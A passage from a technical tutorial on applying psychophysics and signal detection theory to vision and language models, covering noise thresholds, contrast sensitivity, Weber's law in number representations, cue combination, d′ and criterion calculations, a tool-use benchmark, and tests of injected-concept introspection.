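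Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on degraded images, and these networks beat people on the exact type of degradation they had trained on. The skill did not transfer to other types. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. A noise threshold therefore holds only for the type of noise tested and depends heavily on whether the network trained on that type.

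### Where the gap stands now

Models trained on images from the web have seen blur and noise. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture from bent vertical lines or from tiles that are other pictures. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The best models roughly matched the best people on three of the distortions and were far better on the other three, though people did better than the models on the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion.

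Equal accuracy does not mean that people and models fail on the same pictures. Li and colleagues checked this with error consistency, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and E is the share expected from their accuracies alone. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of pictures by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. Between models and people, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for much older models, so the models' errors have not become more like people's even though their accuracy has improved.

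Comparing errors across distortions is difficult because a level of blur and a level of contrast have no common unit. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, convert both to human difficulty:

Δ = (mean logit for distorted images − mean logit for undistorted images) / standard deviation for undistorted images

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose people average a logit of 2.94 on undistorted images, which corresponds to 95% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. A blur that lowers the average to 1.39, or 80% correct, then has a Δ of (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.1. A loss of contrast that lowers accuracy by the same amount has the same Δ, and the two distortions can be compared directly.

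Xu and colleagues applied this scale to existing human data, with four people per condition. People's errors agreed with each other more closely than with almost any model's, and no model came near the level of agreement among people. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start. Under severe distortion, the vision transformers' errors were more human-like. Models trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, did well at both levels. None of the models tested is close to the current frontier, so newer models' errors may be closer to people's.

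### Contrast sensitivity in multimodal models

Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the lowest contrast at which an observer can see a pattern, so a threshold of 0.01 gives a sensitivity of 100. Sensitivity depends on how fine the pattern is, and people are most sensitive at about 4 to 6 cycles of light and dark per degree of visual angle. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how sensitivity changes with the fineness of the pattern in eight open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, by showing them images and asking whether a pattern was present.

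The patterns were random noise, filtered to leave only a narrow range of fineness, at 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8. Each combination of fineness, contrast and prompt wording got ten different images, so each psychometric function rests on 1,600 answers. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve to the rate of yes answers:

P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/a)^b)

Here c is the contrast, a sets the position of the curve and b sets its steepness. The 50% threshold is a × (ln 2)^(1/b). If a is 0.10 and b is 2, the threshold is 0.083 and the sensitivity is 12. The formula has no guess rate, so the fitted curve has to start at zero, and a model that often answers yes to blank images will seem more sensitive than it is. The contrasts also rise in equal steps of about 0.005, so any sensitivity above 200 corresponds to a threshold between zero and the lowest contrast tested. Logarithmic steps would have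 put more levels in that range.

None of the eight models matched the human curve in both shape and height. The table shows five of them. The correlation measures how similar a model's curve is in shape to the human curve, and the error is the typical difference in sensitivity between the two.

| Model | Correlation with human curve | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
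| Magma-8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The two models whose contrast sensitivity curves were closest in shape to the human curve had the largest errors in height. The smaller Qwen model's curve was also much closer to the human shape than the larger one's, so contrast sensitivity does not simply become more human-like as models get larger.

The results depended on the prompt, especially for the InternVL2.5 models. Some of this variation is reasonable, because the 25 wordings included "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a design on the image?", and a careful observer could answer yes to the first and no to the second. LLaVA-1.5 gave the most stable answers, but this is not necessarily a strength, since a model that always answered yes would be completely stable.

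The published curves average sensitivity over all 25 wordings, which gives a few wordings with low thresholds great influence. If one wording gives a threshold of 0.01 and another gives 0.50, the sensitivities are 100 and 2. Their average is 51, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.02, close to the lower one. Averaging the logarithms of the thresholds would give a threshold of 0.07. Reporting the range across wordings would be better still.

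The detection thresholds of two InternVL3 models also predicted which changes to an image would most impair classification. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added noise of different fineness to ordinary photographs, keeping the total distortion constant. Classification accuracy fell most when the noise had the fineness to which the model had been most sensitive in the detection task. Removing detail of that fineness from the photographs also lowered accuracy the most. Two models from one family are a small sample, but any study of thresholds would benefit from the same check.

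### Weber's law for numbers

Numbers in a text have exact values, so they can serve as stimulus levels for text-only models. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, recorded a model's internal activity at each number, and measured how far apart the activity was for every pair. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000, while on a linear scale the second distance is ten times the first. In Llama, the measured distances correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distances and at 0.51 to 0.69 with linear ones. The logarithmic scale also fitted better in Mistral and Qwen, at every layer in the main analysis.

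In the behavioral test, the models chose the larger of two quantities, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Weber's law predicts that accuracy depends on the ratio of the two quantities and not on their difference. Llama and Qwen followed this pattern, with Weber fractions of 0.20 and 0.18, but Mistral did not. Both fractions are within the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% intervals run from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen, so the agreement with people could easily be a coincidence.

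Llama's accuracies also fit a Weber fraction of 0.20 poorly. An observer with that Weber fraction is right 75% of the time at a 20% difference. If the noise is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the same observer should be right about 57% of the time at a 5% difference and almost always at a threefold difference. Llama was right 75% of the time at the 5% difference and 89% at the threefold one. Its accuracy depends only weakly on the ratio, so most of its errors probably have another cause, such as misreading the expressions.

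A clear internal scale may also have little effect on the model's choices. At an early layer of Llama, pushing the activity along the direction that encodes magnitude changed the choices by only 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as pushing it in random directions. At a late layer, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the push had barely more effect than a random one.

When people and animals judge magnitudes, their errors grow in proportion to the magnitude, so if estimates of 10 typically vary by 2, estimates of 100 vary by 20. A follow-up paper, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), measured how much the models' internal activity for each number varied across the five sentences. In Llama, the spread along the magnitude direction fell by about a third with each tenfold increase in the number, and it also fell in the other two models tested. Cacioli concludes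 that learning from text is enough to produce the logarithmic scale but not the biological pattern of noise, which may require physical limits such as a fixed energy budget.

Cacioli acknowledges that the spread across sentences is only a stand-in for noise. This spread was larger for numbers that are common in ordinary text, perhaps because they appear in more varied contexts.

A more serious problem is that "opposite noise" overstates the difference from biology. The magnitude direction is roughly logarithmic, and a constant spread on a logarithmic scale means proportional noise in ordinary units. For example, a spread of 10% is 1 at the number 10 and 10 at the number 100. If the direction is exactly logarithmic, the spread that Cacioli measured grows about 6.5-fold in ordinary units for each tenfold increase in the number, compared with tenfold growth in biology.

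### Combining text and images

When two sources of information about a quantity are noisy, the best weighted average gives more weight to the more reliable one. If the errors are independent, the weight for text is

w = (1/σ_text²) / (1/σ_text² + 1/σ_image²)

where each σ is the standard deviation of the errors from that source. Suppose that a model's estimates from text have errors of 1 unit and those from an image have errors of 3. The best weights are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined error is 0.95. With equal weights the error would be 1.58, so the model would do better to ignore the image. Human experiments have found weights close to the optimal ones.

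In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine language models estimate the ratio of two lines' lengths, the position of a marker on a line, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path. The models received the information as text, as an image or as both, and the experimenters blurred some of the images. In the line task, many models correctly gave blurred images less weight.

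GPT-5 Mini gave too much weight to a poor image. In the maze task, its error from text was 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range, compared with 20% from images. By the formula above, the image should get a weight of about 0.25%, but GPT-5 Mini's estimates still moved toward the value the image indicated. It was one of the most accurate models overall, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. It was also the only model whose reasoning the experimenters could not switch off, which may explain why its text estimates were so good.

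Llama-4 Maverick did better with text and image together than the best weighted average of its separate estimates. This is possible because other ways of combining the sources can outperform a weighted average. For instance, a model given both at once can use the text to identify which part of the image matters. A more flexible statistical model predicted Llama's combined answers better than any weighted average did, as it should if this explanation is correct.

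One of the two benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used for "optimal" can mislead because it measures reliability by how much the model's answers vary, without comparing them to the true values. A model that gave nearly the same wrong answer to every blurred image would seem highly reliable. The other benchmark first corrects the answers using the true values, and is safer whenever the experimenter knows them.

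### Making a comparison with people fair

People and models must choose among the same answers for their scores to be comparable. In one of RichardWebster and colleagues' tasks, the networks chose among 1,000 categories and the people among three. An observer who recognizes the object on half the trials and guesses on the rest scores 67% with three options but 50% with 1,000. A short list also removes most opportunities to mistake one breed of dog for another. People's higher scores in this task are therefore weak evidence that they see better.

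Geirhos and colleagues gave humans and networks the same 16 categories. The networks' original 1,000 categories included over a hundred breeds of dog, so the experimenters added the probabilities of all the breeds to get the probability of "dog". This can bias the answer toward groups with many members. If a network spreads its probability evenly over the 1,000 categories because the picture is pure noise, a group of 100 breeds gets 10%, a group with a single member gets 0.1%, and the network always answers "dog". Li and colleagues removed this bias by averaging the probabilities within each group instead.

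Viewing conditions are harder to equalize. The networks of 2018 processed an image in a single pass, while the human brain can keep processing an image after seeing it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to interrupt further processing. Li and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds. When conditions can't be matched exactly, researchers can check which side the mismatch favors. People beat the 2018 networks despite the short glimpse, and the best recent models matched or beat people who had much longer to look, so neither result depends on giving the winner easier conditions.

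The choice of stimulus units can also bias a comparison between models and people. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues assumed 64 pixels per degree of visual angle, as for a person at a typical distance from a screen, but a model has no viewing distance. Assuming 32 pixels per degree instead would halve the spatial frequency assigned to every pattern and shift the model's whole curve relative to the human one. The position of a peak in a model's curve is therefore weak evidence about whether the model is like a person, unless the result holds for a range of assumed distances.

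Networks and people should be tested on equally noisy stimuli, and preferably equally familiar ones, since a network trained on the test noise has an advantage over a person seeing it for the first time. The comparison should also account for variability among people, who disagree with each other enough that a perfect copy of one person would not agree perfectly with another. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the agreement between a model and people by the agreement among people. If those values are 0.3 and 0.5, the model reaches 60% of the human level. Values of 0.03 and 0.05 also give 60%, but the result is almost meaningless, so Xu and colleagues leave out images so degraded that people can only guess.

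Finally, the method of reading out the answer can produce the effect by itself. In RichardWebster and colleagues' two-picture task, the experimenters determined each network's answer by computing which picture produced internal activity more similar to the sample's. A different measure of similarity might have given a different threshold. Other studies train a separate classifier on a network's internal activity, so the threshold depends partly on how good the classifier is, as Hernández-Cámara and colleagues point out. Such a classifier can show that information is present, but the experiments on Llama's late layers suggest that a model may make little use of that information.

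Asking the model directly avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the answer format. In the Weber's law study, the models chose by position under the original format, so their accuracy was 50%. After the researcher labeled the options A and B and used each model's standard chat format, accuracy on the main task rose to 75–84%.

An easy control in the same format can expose such failures. Mistral scored 75% on comparisons such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight", but exactly 50% on plain numerals such as 47 and 83, where it always favored one position. The study attributes this to a weakness in how Mistral uses magnitudes. But in another of its experiments, which worded the prompts differently, both Mistral and Llama got over 97% of numeral comparisons right. The failure therefore seems to come from the question format, so Mistral's Weber fraction is also in doubt.

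## Separating sensitivity from willingness to respond

Signal detection theory turns a hit rate and a false-alarm rate into two numbers, d′ for sensitivity and c for the criterion. The calculation depends on assumptions about the evidence, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test those assumptions.

### From two rates to d′ and c

Over many trials without a signal, the model's evidence forms a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Signal trials form a curve of the same shape with an average higher by d′. The curves overlap, so some trials without a signal produce more evidence than some trials with one. The hit rate is the share of the signal curve above the model's cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the no-signal curve above it.

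An experimenter sees only the two rates and has to work back to the curves using the function z. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The function is called NORM.S.INV in Excel and qnorm in R. If a model responds on 84% of signal trials and 16% of the other trials, its cut-off is about one standard deviation below the signal average and one above the average for the other trials, so the two averages are about two standard deviations apart.

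With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the formulas given by Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the cut-off. It is positive for a model that responds reluctantly and negative for one that responds readily. Here are three invented models:

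| Model | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.28 | −0.52 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 0.80 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.81 | +0.38 | 0.80 |
| C | 99% | 50% | 2.33 | 0.00 | 2.33 | −1.16 | 0.745 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. A and B have the same balanced accuracy and the same sensitivity, and differ only in how readily they respond. C has the highest sensitivity but the lowest balanced accuracy, because its cut-off is so low that it responds on half of the trials that have no signal. If all three had their cut-offs at the midpoint, C would be right on 88% of both kinds of trial, and A and B on 82%. If C raised its cut-off until its hit rate fell to A's 90%, its false-alarm rate would be 15%, compared with A's 30%.

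Establishing C's advantage takes a lot of data, because z magnifies small differences between rates near 0 and 1. If C missed two signals in 100 instead of one, its d′ would drop from 2.33 to 2.05. The difference of 0.52 between C and A has a standard error of about 0.45 with 100 trials of each kind, and 0.14 with 1,000 of each.

Sources use different conventions, so it is easy to copy a formula with the wrong sign. The online tutorial *Signal Detection* works through A's two rates and gets the same d′, but it defines z from the other end of the curve, so it subtracts in the opposite order. Landy measures c from the average of the non-signal curve instead of from the midpoint. On that definition C has a criterion of 0, which would mean no bias under the midpoint convention.

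The formula for d′ also gives a threshold that does not depend on the cut-off. The model in the first section, whose evidence rises by one standard deviation for every 4 points of contrast, had a 50% threshold of 5.1% contrast with one cut-off and 2.1% with a lower one. If the experimenter computes d′ at each contrast, using the same false-alarm rate from the blank pictures, d′ reaches 1 at 4% contrast with either cut-off. The contrasts should be in random order, as in Landy's example, so that the model can't adopt a different cut-off for each one.

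### Rates of 0 and 1

A model that never gives a false alarm has a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a response and one trial to each kind of trial:

H = (hits + ½) / (signal trials + 1)

FA = (false alarms + ½) / (other trials + 1)

Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of this correction apply it to every rate, whether extreme or not. It has little effect on ordinary data. In Landy's example of 47 hits and 21 false alarms, each out of 60 trials, it lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15. A common alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing a rate of 0 with ½ divided by the number of trials, but it gives biased estimates of sensitivity.

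With extreme rates, the corrected d′ depends heavily on the number of trials. Take a model that responds on 70% of signal trials and never on the others:

| Trials of each kind | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected false-alarm rate | 2.4% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A model that makes no false alarms appears to get better as the experiment gets longer. An experimenter comparing two such models should give both the same number of trials and treat each d′ as a rough lower limit. Harder non-signal trials would produce some false alarms and so allow a real estimate of d′.

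### What keeps d′ fixed when the bias changes

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is unaffected by response bias if the signal and noise distributions are both normal and have the same standard deviation. Any manipulation used to shift the criterion must also leave the evidence unchanged. Telling a reasoning model to be careful might make it examine each case for longer, and changing the sampling temperature can change the answer whose confidence the experimenter is measuring.

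Telling the model how common signals are should affect only the criterion. How far the criterion should move follows from Landy's account of the ideal observer. With c measured from the midpoint, the best value is

c = ln(r / k) / d′

where r is the number of non-signal trials per signal trial, and k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one trial in 100 contains a signal and a miss is 20 times as bad, r/k is 99/20. A model with a d′ of 1.81 should then set c at +0.89, which means 51% hits and 4% false alarms. That many misses may look like a defect, but a lower cut-off would cost more in false alarms than it saved.

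If the share of signal trials rises from 20% to 80%, r falls from 4 to ¼, and the same model should lower c by 1.5. People typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found the same in six open-weight base models that were told how common the signal was. Most of their assistant-trained versions moved further than the stated odds justified.

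### ROC curves and unequal variances

A yes/no task gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and any such pair fits two normal curves with equal standard deviations. To test that assumption, the experimenter needs several pairs from the same observer. Confidence ratings supply them. Suppose that a model rates 100 fraudulent and 100 legitimate payments from 1 (surely legitimate) to 5 (surely fraud). Counting only a 5 as a "fraud" answer gives one pair of rates, counting 4 and 5 gives a second, and so on:

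| Ratings counted as "fraud" | 5 | 4–5 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50% | 75% | 84% | 91% |
| False alarms | 2% | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| d′ | 2.05 | 1.67 | 1.49 | 1.34 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, is here the chance that a random fraudulent payment gets stronger evidence of fraud than a random legitimate one. An AUC of 0.5 means the evidence is no better than chance at telling the two apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.86, a slight underestimate because the true curve lies above the lines. A smooth curve fitted assuming normally distributed evidence gives 0.87.

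The ratings come from one model judging one set of payments, yet d′ falls by a third as the cut-off moves. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) shows why. The slope of the line equals the standard deviation of the non-signal evidence divided by that of the signal evidence, so it would be 1 if the two were equal. Here it is 0.65, so the standard deviation for fraudulent payments is about one and a half times that for legitimate ones. This is plausible, since some frauds are blatant and others look ordinary.

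The measure d_a allows for the difference. With s for the slope,

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

For the payments, it stays between 1.56 and 1.59 at all four cut-offs. The formula in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) has s multiplying z(H) instead, which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio of the standard deviations.

Cacioli had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer trivia questions. Correct answers counted as signal trials and wrong ones as noise, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The zROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. On one question set at a temperature of 1, it was 0.63 and 0.57 for the two chat models and 0.78 for the base model, compared with about 0.80 in human recognition memory. A single d′ would therefore be an unreliable measure of these models'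 sensitivity.

The direction of the inequality is less certain. If the evidence were normally distributed, a direct fit of the ratio of standard deviations would match the slope. For the base model, that fit gave 1.17, which implies that the evidence varied less for correct answers than for wrong ones. The curves are evidently not normal, so AUC is a safer measure than d_a because it assumes no particular shape.

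Ratings can also reveal sensitivity that an extreme criterion hides. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model called more than 16% of the AI messages "AI" under any of five prompts. But the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a high criterion caused much of its failure. For GPT-5.4-mini the AUC was 0.20 to 0.34. Reluctance to answer "AI" affects both kinds of message alike, so it can't push the AUC below 0.5. GPT-5.4-mini must have treated signs of human writing as signs of AI.

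### Converting forced-choice results

In a forced-choice task with two alternatives, the observer picks the one with more evidence. The average difference in evidence is d′, but the difference combines the noise of both alternatives, so its standard deviation is √2. The proportion of correct choices P is then the share of a bell curve below d′/√2, and

d′ = √2 × z(P)

Model A, with a d′ of 1.81, should correctly pick the signal in 90% of pairs. The common 75% threshold corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. The proportion correct should also equal the AUC from the ratings, whatever the shape of the curves, as long as the evidence is the same in both tasks.

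Converting accuracy to d′ assumes that the observer doesn't favor a position. If a model is right 95% of the time when the signal comes first and 65% when it comes second, its accuracy is 80%, which converts to a d′ of 1.19. Accounting for the preference means treating "first" as the response, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 35%, and dividing the usual d′ by √2, which gives 1.44. Ignoring the preference therefore underestimates the model's sensitivity by about a sixth. With more than two alternatives, there is no formula this simple, and software does the conversion.

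Converting scores to d′ puts two tasks in the same units but does not make them equally hard. In Cacioli's results, Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked the right answer from four options 97.5% of the time, a d′ of 3.31, but its d_a from the log-probabilities was 1.39. Part of the gap is probably because a program selected the wrong answers in the first task, while those in the second were generated by the model itself and so were already likely under the model. The automatic scoring also marked many correct answers as wrong, which lowers d_a.

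### FlipAct: a common scale for the criterion

A c from an ordinary benchmark is hard to compare with a c from another, because its zero point depends on the examples that each benchmark happens to contain. FlipAct, the test from October 2026 in which Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, avoids this by computing the evidence for each question. If v is how far the situation is from normal and t is the effect of the tool, the evidence score is

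E = |v| − |v + t|

This is how much closer to normal the tool brings things, and the right answer is yes whenever E is above zero. Many of the questions come in sets of four, with two tools and two situations:

| | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | E = +2, yes | E = −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | E = −2, no | E = +3, yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools and the rooms, so a model that knows what a humidifier does must still read which room the humidifier is in. The main set has 1,880 questions about heat, light, moisture and other physical properties. Language models rated each tool's direction and strength, and the rule then determined the correct answers from these ratings. The strength ratings are rough. A model from another family agreed exactly on only two thirds of them, though it never differed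 by more than one step. The ranking of the models hardly changed when the ratings were altered enough to change a quarter of the answers.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each model's yes answers:

P(yes) = σ(a(E − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and the crossing point τ, the score at which the curve reaches 50% approval, is the criterion. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B have nearly the same slope, 0.58 and 0.57, but their crossing points are +0.14 and +2.68. On the fitted curves, Qwen3-32B approves 75% of actions that score +2 and 22% of those that score −2, while Qwen3.5-27B approves 40% and 6%.

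The test covered 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter version. It also correlated with d′ on four other benchmarks about when to act, at about 0.7 on three of them but only 0.02 on the fourth, When2Tool.

The answers do not follow the smooth curve, however. These are the median rates for the 21 models with a reliable crossing point:

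| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rate of yes answers jumps between scores of −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. Models' answers depend on whether a tool pushes in the right direction, and depend little on how much it helps. Every question with a score of 0 describes a slight overshoot, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot, and models approve of these about as often as of helpful actions. They approve of other pointless actions less often, with a median yes rate of 8% when the situation was already normal.

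A step function predicted new answers as well as the logistic curve did, so the curve's slope mainly reflects the height of the step. Nine of the 21 models never reach a 50% yes rate, so a crossing point (τ) of +2.68 does not mean that a model would say yes if the tool were only a little more helpful. Across models, τ is almost exactly proportional to c divided by d′. For the same c of 0.5, a model with a d′ of 1 has a τ of about 1.5, and one with a d′ of 0.5 has a τ of about 3.1. Part of the drift of τ toward zero in larger models therefore comes from better sensitivity.

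### Reluctance to act and preference for "no"

Of the 21 models, 18 had a positive crossing point, so they answered yes less often than they should have under the rule. Size alone does not determine the crossing point, since two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had values of +2.18 and −1.10.

A positive value can mean that a model wants strong evidence before it recommends acting, or that it likes the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated the two by also asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where "no" means act. Let T be the model's threshold on the evidence and b its preference for "no". After recoding the answers as "act" or "don't act", the crossing point is T + b for the ordinary question and T − b for the reversed one. Half the sum of the two gives T, and half the difference gives b:

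| Model | Ordinary question | Reversed questions | Threshold T | Preference b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Qwen3.5-27B answers "no" to most questions whether "yes" means "act" or "don't act", and it no longer appears cautious once this preference for "no" is removed. Phi-4 says that using the tool is unwise under both wordings, so its caution concerns the action. Of the 16 models that answered the reversed questions, four resembled Qwen3.5-27B and the other twelve remained cautious. Some values lie outside the range of the evidence scores, so only their signs can be trusted. Five rewordings that kept "yes" meaning "act" changed the results little.

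Letting a model reason before answering raised sensitivity significantly in four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer and in none of the larger ones. In several larger models, it made the criterion less cautious instead. For example, the crossing point of Qwen3-8B fell from +2.78 to +1.69.

### Moving the criterion without moving sensitivity

If sensitivity and criterion are separate properties of a model, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues first tried this by steering the model's internal activity. They derived the steering direction from the difference between a model's own yes and no answers on FlipAct, then tested it on When2Call, a benchmark in which models choose whether to call a software tool. Mistral-Small's rate of calls rose from 37% to 55%, and its criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by 3 points because the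 extra calls included many false alarms.

Steering was less dependable across a wider set of models. Eleven of 16 moved significantly toward acting, but only four also passed the checks against random directions and against known directions for refusal and sycophancy. The experimenters considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so the stability of d′ under steering is partly a result of that selection.

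Distillation provides a stronger test. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate their own steered copies on half of the questions, then removed the steering and tested them on the other half:

| Model | τ before | τ after | a before | a after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 65% → 70% |
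| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59% → 62% |

Imitating a copy steered in a random direction had little effect. None of the changes in sensitivity was significant, but this does not show that sensitivity stayed the same. The data rule out a change larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but not for the other two models, and Mistral-Small's slope fell by more than a quarter.

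The new criterion carried over to six other benchmarks. In all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that could be scored, c moved toward acting, and AUC changed by no more than 0.02 wherever it was available. Balanced accuracy rose for models that had been too cautious on a benchmark and mostly fell for those that had been too ready to act. Mistral-Small lost almost 10 points on When2Tool, where it already caught nearly every case that needed a tool, so acting more often could add little except false alarms.

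On the QuestBench benchmark, the d′ of Qwen3-8B rose by 0.72, while its AUC fell slightly. Nearly all of the apparent gain in sensitivity came from unequal variances. The slope of the model's ROC curve on the z scale was 1.42, and c fell by about 2. With that slope, a shift of that size raises d′ by about 0.69 even if the evidence stays the same.

Much of the change from distillation was a preference for the word "yes". On FlipAct, most of the shift changed direction when the questions were reversed. To test whether anything else transferred, Dong and colleagues trained two of the models to imitate copies that simply favored "yes". On the two benchmarks without a yes/no answer, these models shifted less than those trained on steered copies, so some general readiness to act also transferred.

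Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity by 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and it brought the crossing point close to zero. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

FlipAct's criterion also poorly predicts how readily a model acts on other benchmarks. Across 18 models, its correlation with c measured on When2Call and QuestBench was close to zero, and on When2Tool it was 0.19. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL it was 0.51, but it falls to 0.21 when three of the models are excluded. FlipAct's questions all follow one template about physical situations, and none of the models is near the current frontier.

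The available answers can affect the criterion as much as the subject does. JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, had a c of −1.15 on When2Call when it judged whether a tool call was right. When it could also choose to ask for missing information or to decline, its c was +0.02. A developer who wants to know how readily a model will act should therefore measure the criterion with the choices the model will have in use.

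## When a preference for one answer looks like detection

Calculating d′ assumes that the model applies the same cut-off on trials with and without a signal. If the signal biases the model toward saying yes, the hit rate rises while the false-alarm rate stays the same, and the model appears to detect something. This problem has come up in experiments where researchers ask a language model whether someone has tampered with its internal activity.

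### Lindsey's injected thoughts

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activity while the model processes text. McKenzie and colleagues used it to push models off topic. To make a vector for a concept such as bread, the experimenter records the activity for a prompt about bread and subtracts the average activity for prompts about other words.

Lindsey (2026) used such vectors as a stimulus in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told several Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activity, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never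 reported one. Their actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, but even at 3%, d′ would be 1.0.

Lindsey also checked whether the injection merely made the model more likely to say yes. The same vectors did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The vector might also have pushed the model to mention the concept, and claiming a detection might have been the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

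Counting yes answers can mislead. In one variation, the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", and Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. But only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

### The same rise in "yes" on every question

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept while the model read one sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, the log-odds of "YES" were −3.96, a probability of about 2%. After they subtracted this preference for "NO", the apparent detection accuracy reached 97.3% for strong injections at the earliest layer.

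They then made the same injections and asked factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the setting that gave 97.3%, the injection raised the log-odds of yes by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01. The average difference matters because the correlation would be just as high if the increase on the detection question had always been twice as large. Since the increases were nearly equal on average, a general shift toward yes was enough to explain the whole increase on the detection question.

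Trials without an injection would not have revealed that the model had only become more likely to say yes to any question. A rise of 3.19 takes the log-odds of yes to −0.77 and the probability of yes from 2% to 32%. Treating 2% as the false-alarm rate and 32% as the hit rate gives a d′ of 1.6, which would look like detection.

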